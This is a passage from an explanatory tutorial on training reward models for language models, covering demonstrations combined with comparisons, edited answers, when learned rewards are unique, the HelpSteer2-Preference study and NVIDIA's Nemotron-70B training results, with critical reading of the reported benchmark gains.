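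The 2025 conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, reports tests on language models and simulated robots. In these tests, its method reportedly beats existing methods by large margins, especially when one dataset is much bigger than the other. The published reward-model scores show more modest gains. The tutorial gives the RewardBench accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with and without demonstrations.

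| RewardBench category | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Harder chat questions | 56.58% | 55.37% |
| Safety | 63.69% | 63.98% |
| Reasoning | 69.22% | 76.75% |
| Average of all four categories | 71.15% | 72.63% |

The whole gain came from reasoning, and the other three categories together lost a little. For this test, the losing answers came from the base model, and the researchers then trained the reward model on the combined data. So the test measures the value of adding demonstration pairs, but not the value of the alternation that is supposed to keep the reward model up to date. The joint model also had more training data than the model it was compared with.

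The feedback also came from models rather than people. The demonstrations were model-written dialogues from UltraChat, and GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset. Feedback from a person whose demonstrations and comparisons conflict, as in the table of short and long answers, would be a harder test.

### Edited answers

A person can also produce a demonstration and a comparison in one act. An annotator who has picked the better of two answers can go on to rewrite it, which gives the ranking

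edited > chosen > rejected

The edited answer is a correction, and it also serves as a demonstration for fine-tuning. The choice formula treats the ranking as two choices, first the edited answer from all three and then one of the remaining two. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Splitting the ranking into three ordinary pairs overstates what the annotator contributed, because the preference for the edited answer over the rejected one follows from the other two pairs.

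An edited answer is probably safer to use as the preferred answer in a comparison than one a person wrote from scratch. It keeps most of the model's wording, so the two versions differ mainly where the annotator saw a fault, and the reward model has fewer signs of human authorship to learn from. But if annotators mostly add sentences, the reward model can still learn that longer is better. The label also depends on the annotator's opinion of their own edit, which a colleague could check by comparing the two versions without knowing which one was edited.

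### When is the reward unique?

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. According to the tutorial, fixing the reward of one reference answer makes the best-fitting reward unique. The tutorial gives no proof, but win rates determine the differences in reward between answers, as they did between the delivery robot's routes, so one known reward gives all the others.

This reasoning depends on two conditions that the tutorial leaves out. A chain of comparisons must connect every answer to the reference answer. Also, no answer can win every comparison, because the likelihood would then keep rising with its reward without reaching a maximum. Many language-model datasets break the second condition because they have only one label per pair, so the preferred answer has never lost. The learned rewards still stay finite because one network has to fit thousands of prompts and training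 stops after a limited number of steps.

Demonstrations still require a reference answer, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes Z(x) but not π_r. However, they can determine the reward gap between two answers that nobody compared, if demonstrators sometimes write one and sometimes the other, because the gap follows from the two frequencies. This gap is in units of α, so α acts like 1/β for the demonstrations, and a badly chosen α will make the demonstrations and comparisons appear to imply gaps of different sizes.

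### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested ratings against comparisons on the same prompts and answers, which existing public datasets had not allowed. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Three to five people labelled each pair.

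Ratings and comparisons largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons add the most information when ratings tie. The agreement is weaker evidence of label quality because the same people gave both labels in one sitting. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they rated the second higher in 39.3% and the first higher in 33.9%. Either the second answers were better or a habit of favoring the second answer affected both labels.

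The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, leaving 7,118. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Removing disagreement was bound to raise this figure, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

For the ratings, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model by regression, minimizing the squared gap between its output and the helpfulness mark. For the comparisons, they tried three losses, where m is 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of preference:

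- Regular: −log F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))
- Margin: −log F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m)
- Scaled: −m · log F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

Suppose the winning response's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and the annotator called the winner much better. The regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss pushes the reward gap to at least about 3, while the scaled loss counts the annotator's answer three times.

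The researchers combined the two label types by training the regression model first and then using its weights as the starting point for the comparison model. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

| Training | Started from scratch | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only (helpfulness) | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, regular loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
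| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings alone and comparisons alone did about equally well when the comparison model used the strength of preference. Combining them helped only with the scaled loss, by 0.7 points over ratings alone. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so that would be about 21 pairs if they all counted equally. Moving the weights further in the direction from the ratings model to the combined model raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1. More than 25 settings were tried for how far to move them, so some of that 0.4-point gain may be luck. The result led the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024, ahead of a model at 93.8.

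That rival was ahead on the harder chat questions, 91.4 to 85.7. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where people had decided the right answer, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided it. The rival's training mix included data that GPT-4 had judged. A reward model trained partly on an AI's labels can therefore look better on a benchmark simply because the same AI decided the benchmark's right answers.

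Two other results suggest that adding labels does not always help. A regression model trained on all five rated qualities scored 92.4, below the one trained on helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better answer, and these scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer. The free-form reasons came from fewer than 7,000 tasks, so a larger or more structured set might give better results.

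The scores don't show which mixture makes the best use of an annotation budget. The joined model had both sets of labels and each of the others had only one, so part of the gain may come from having more labels of any kind. A fair test would be to spend the money for the comparisons on rating more answers and see whether the score of 93.0 rises as much. An annotator who has already read both answers to rate them can probably compare them at little extra cost, so asking for comparisons is sensible even if the gain is slight.

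Joining the models this way also loses the fixed zero that ratings provide. The ratings model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a team can use it to discard every answer below a given score. The final joined model's outputs ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### A released model

NVIDIA used this joined reward model to train the language model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which it released. Training started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and used a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the average of the other three. Adding a constant to all four rewards doesn't change these differences, so the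 reward doesn't need a fixed zero here.

On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts where GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses, the score rose from 55.7 to 85.0. PPO, a different training algorithm, reached only 58.6 with the same reward model. Training directly on the comparisons with DPO gave 52.6 to 52.9, no better than the starting model. The training algorithm therefore made a far larger difference than 0.7 points of reward-model accuracy would be expected to make, and the final score is weak evidence of how much the mixture of labels contributed.

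The released model's answers were also about 27% longer than the starting model's on another benchmark, MT-Bench. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the score still rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. But GPT-4-Turbo judged AlpacaEval too, and Wang and colleagues caution that it may be too weak to judge models this strong.
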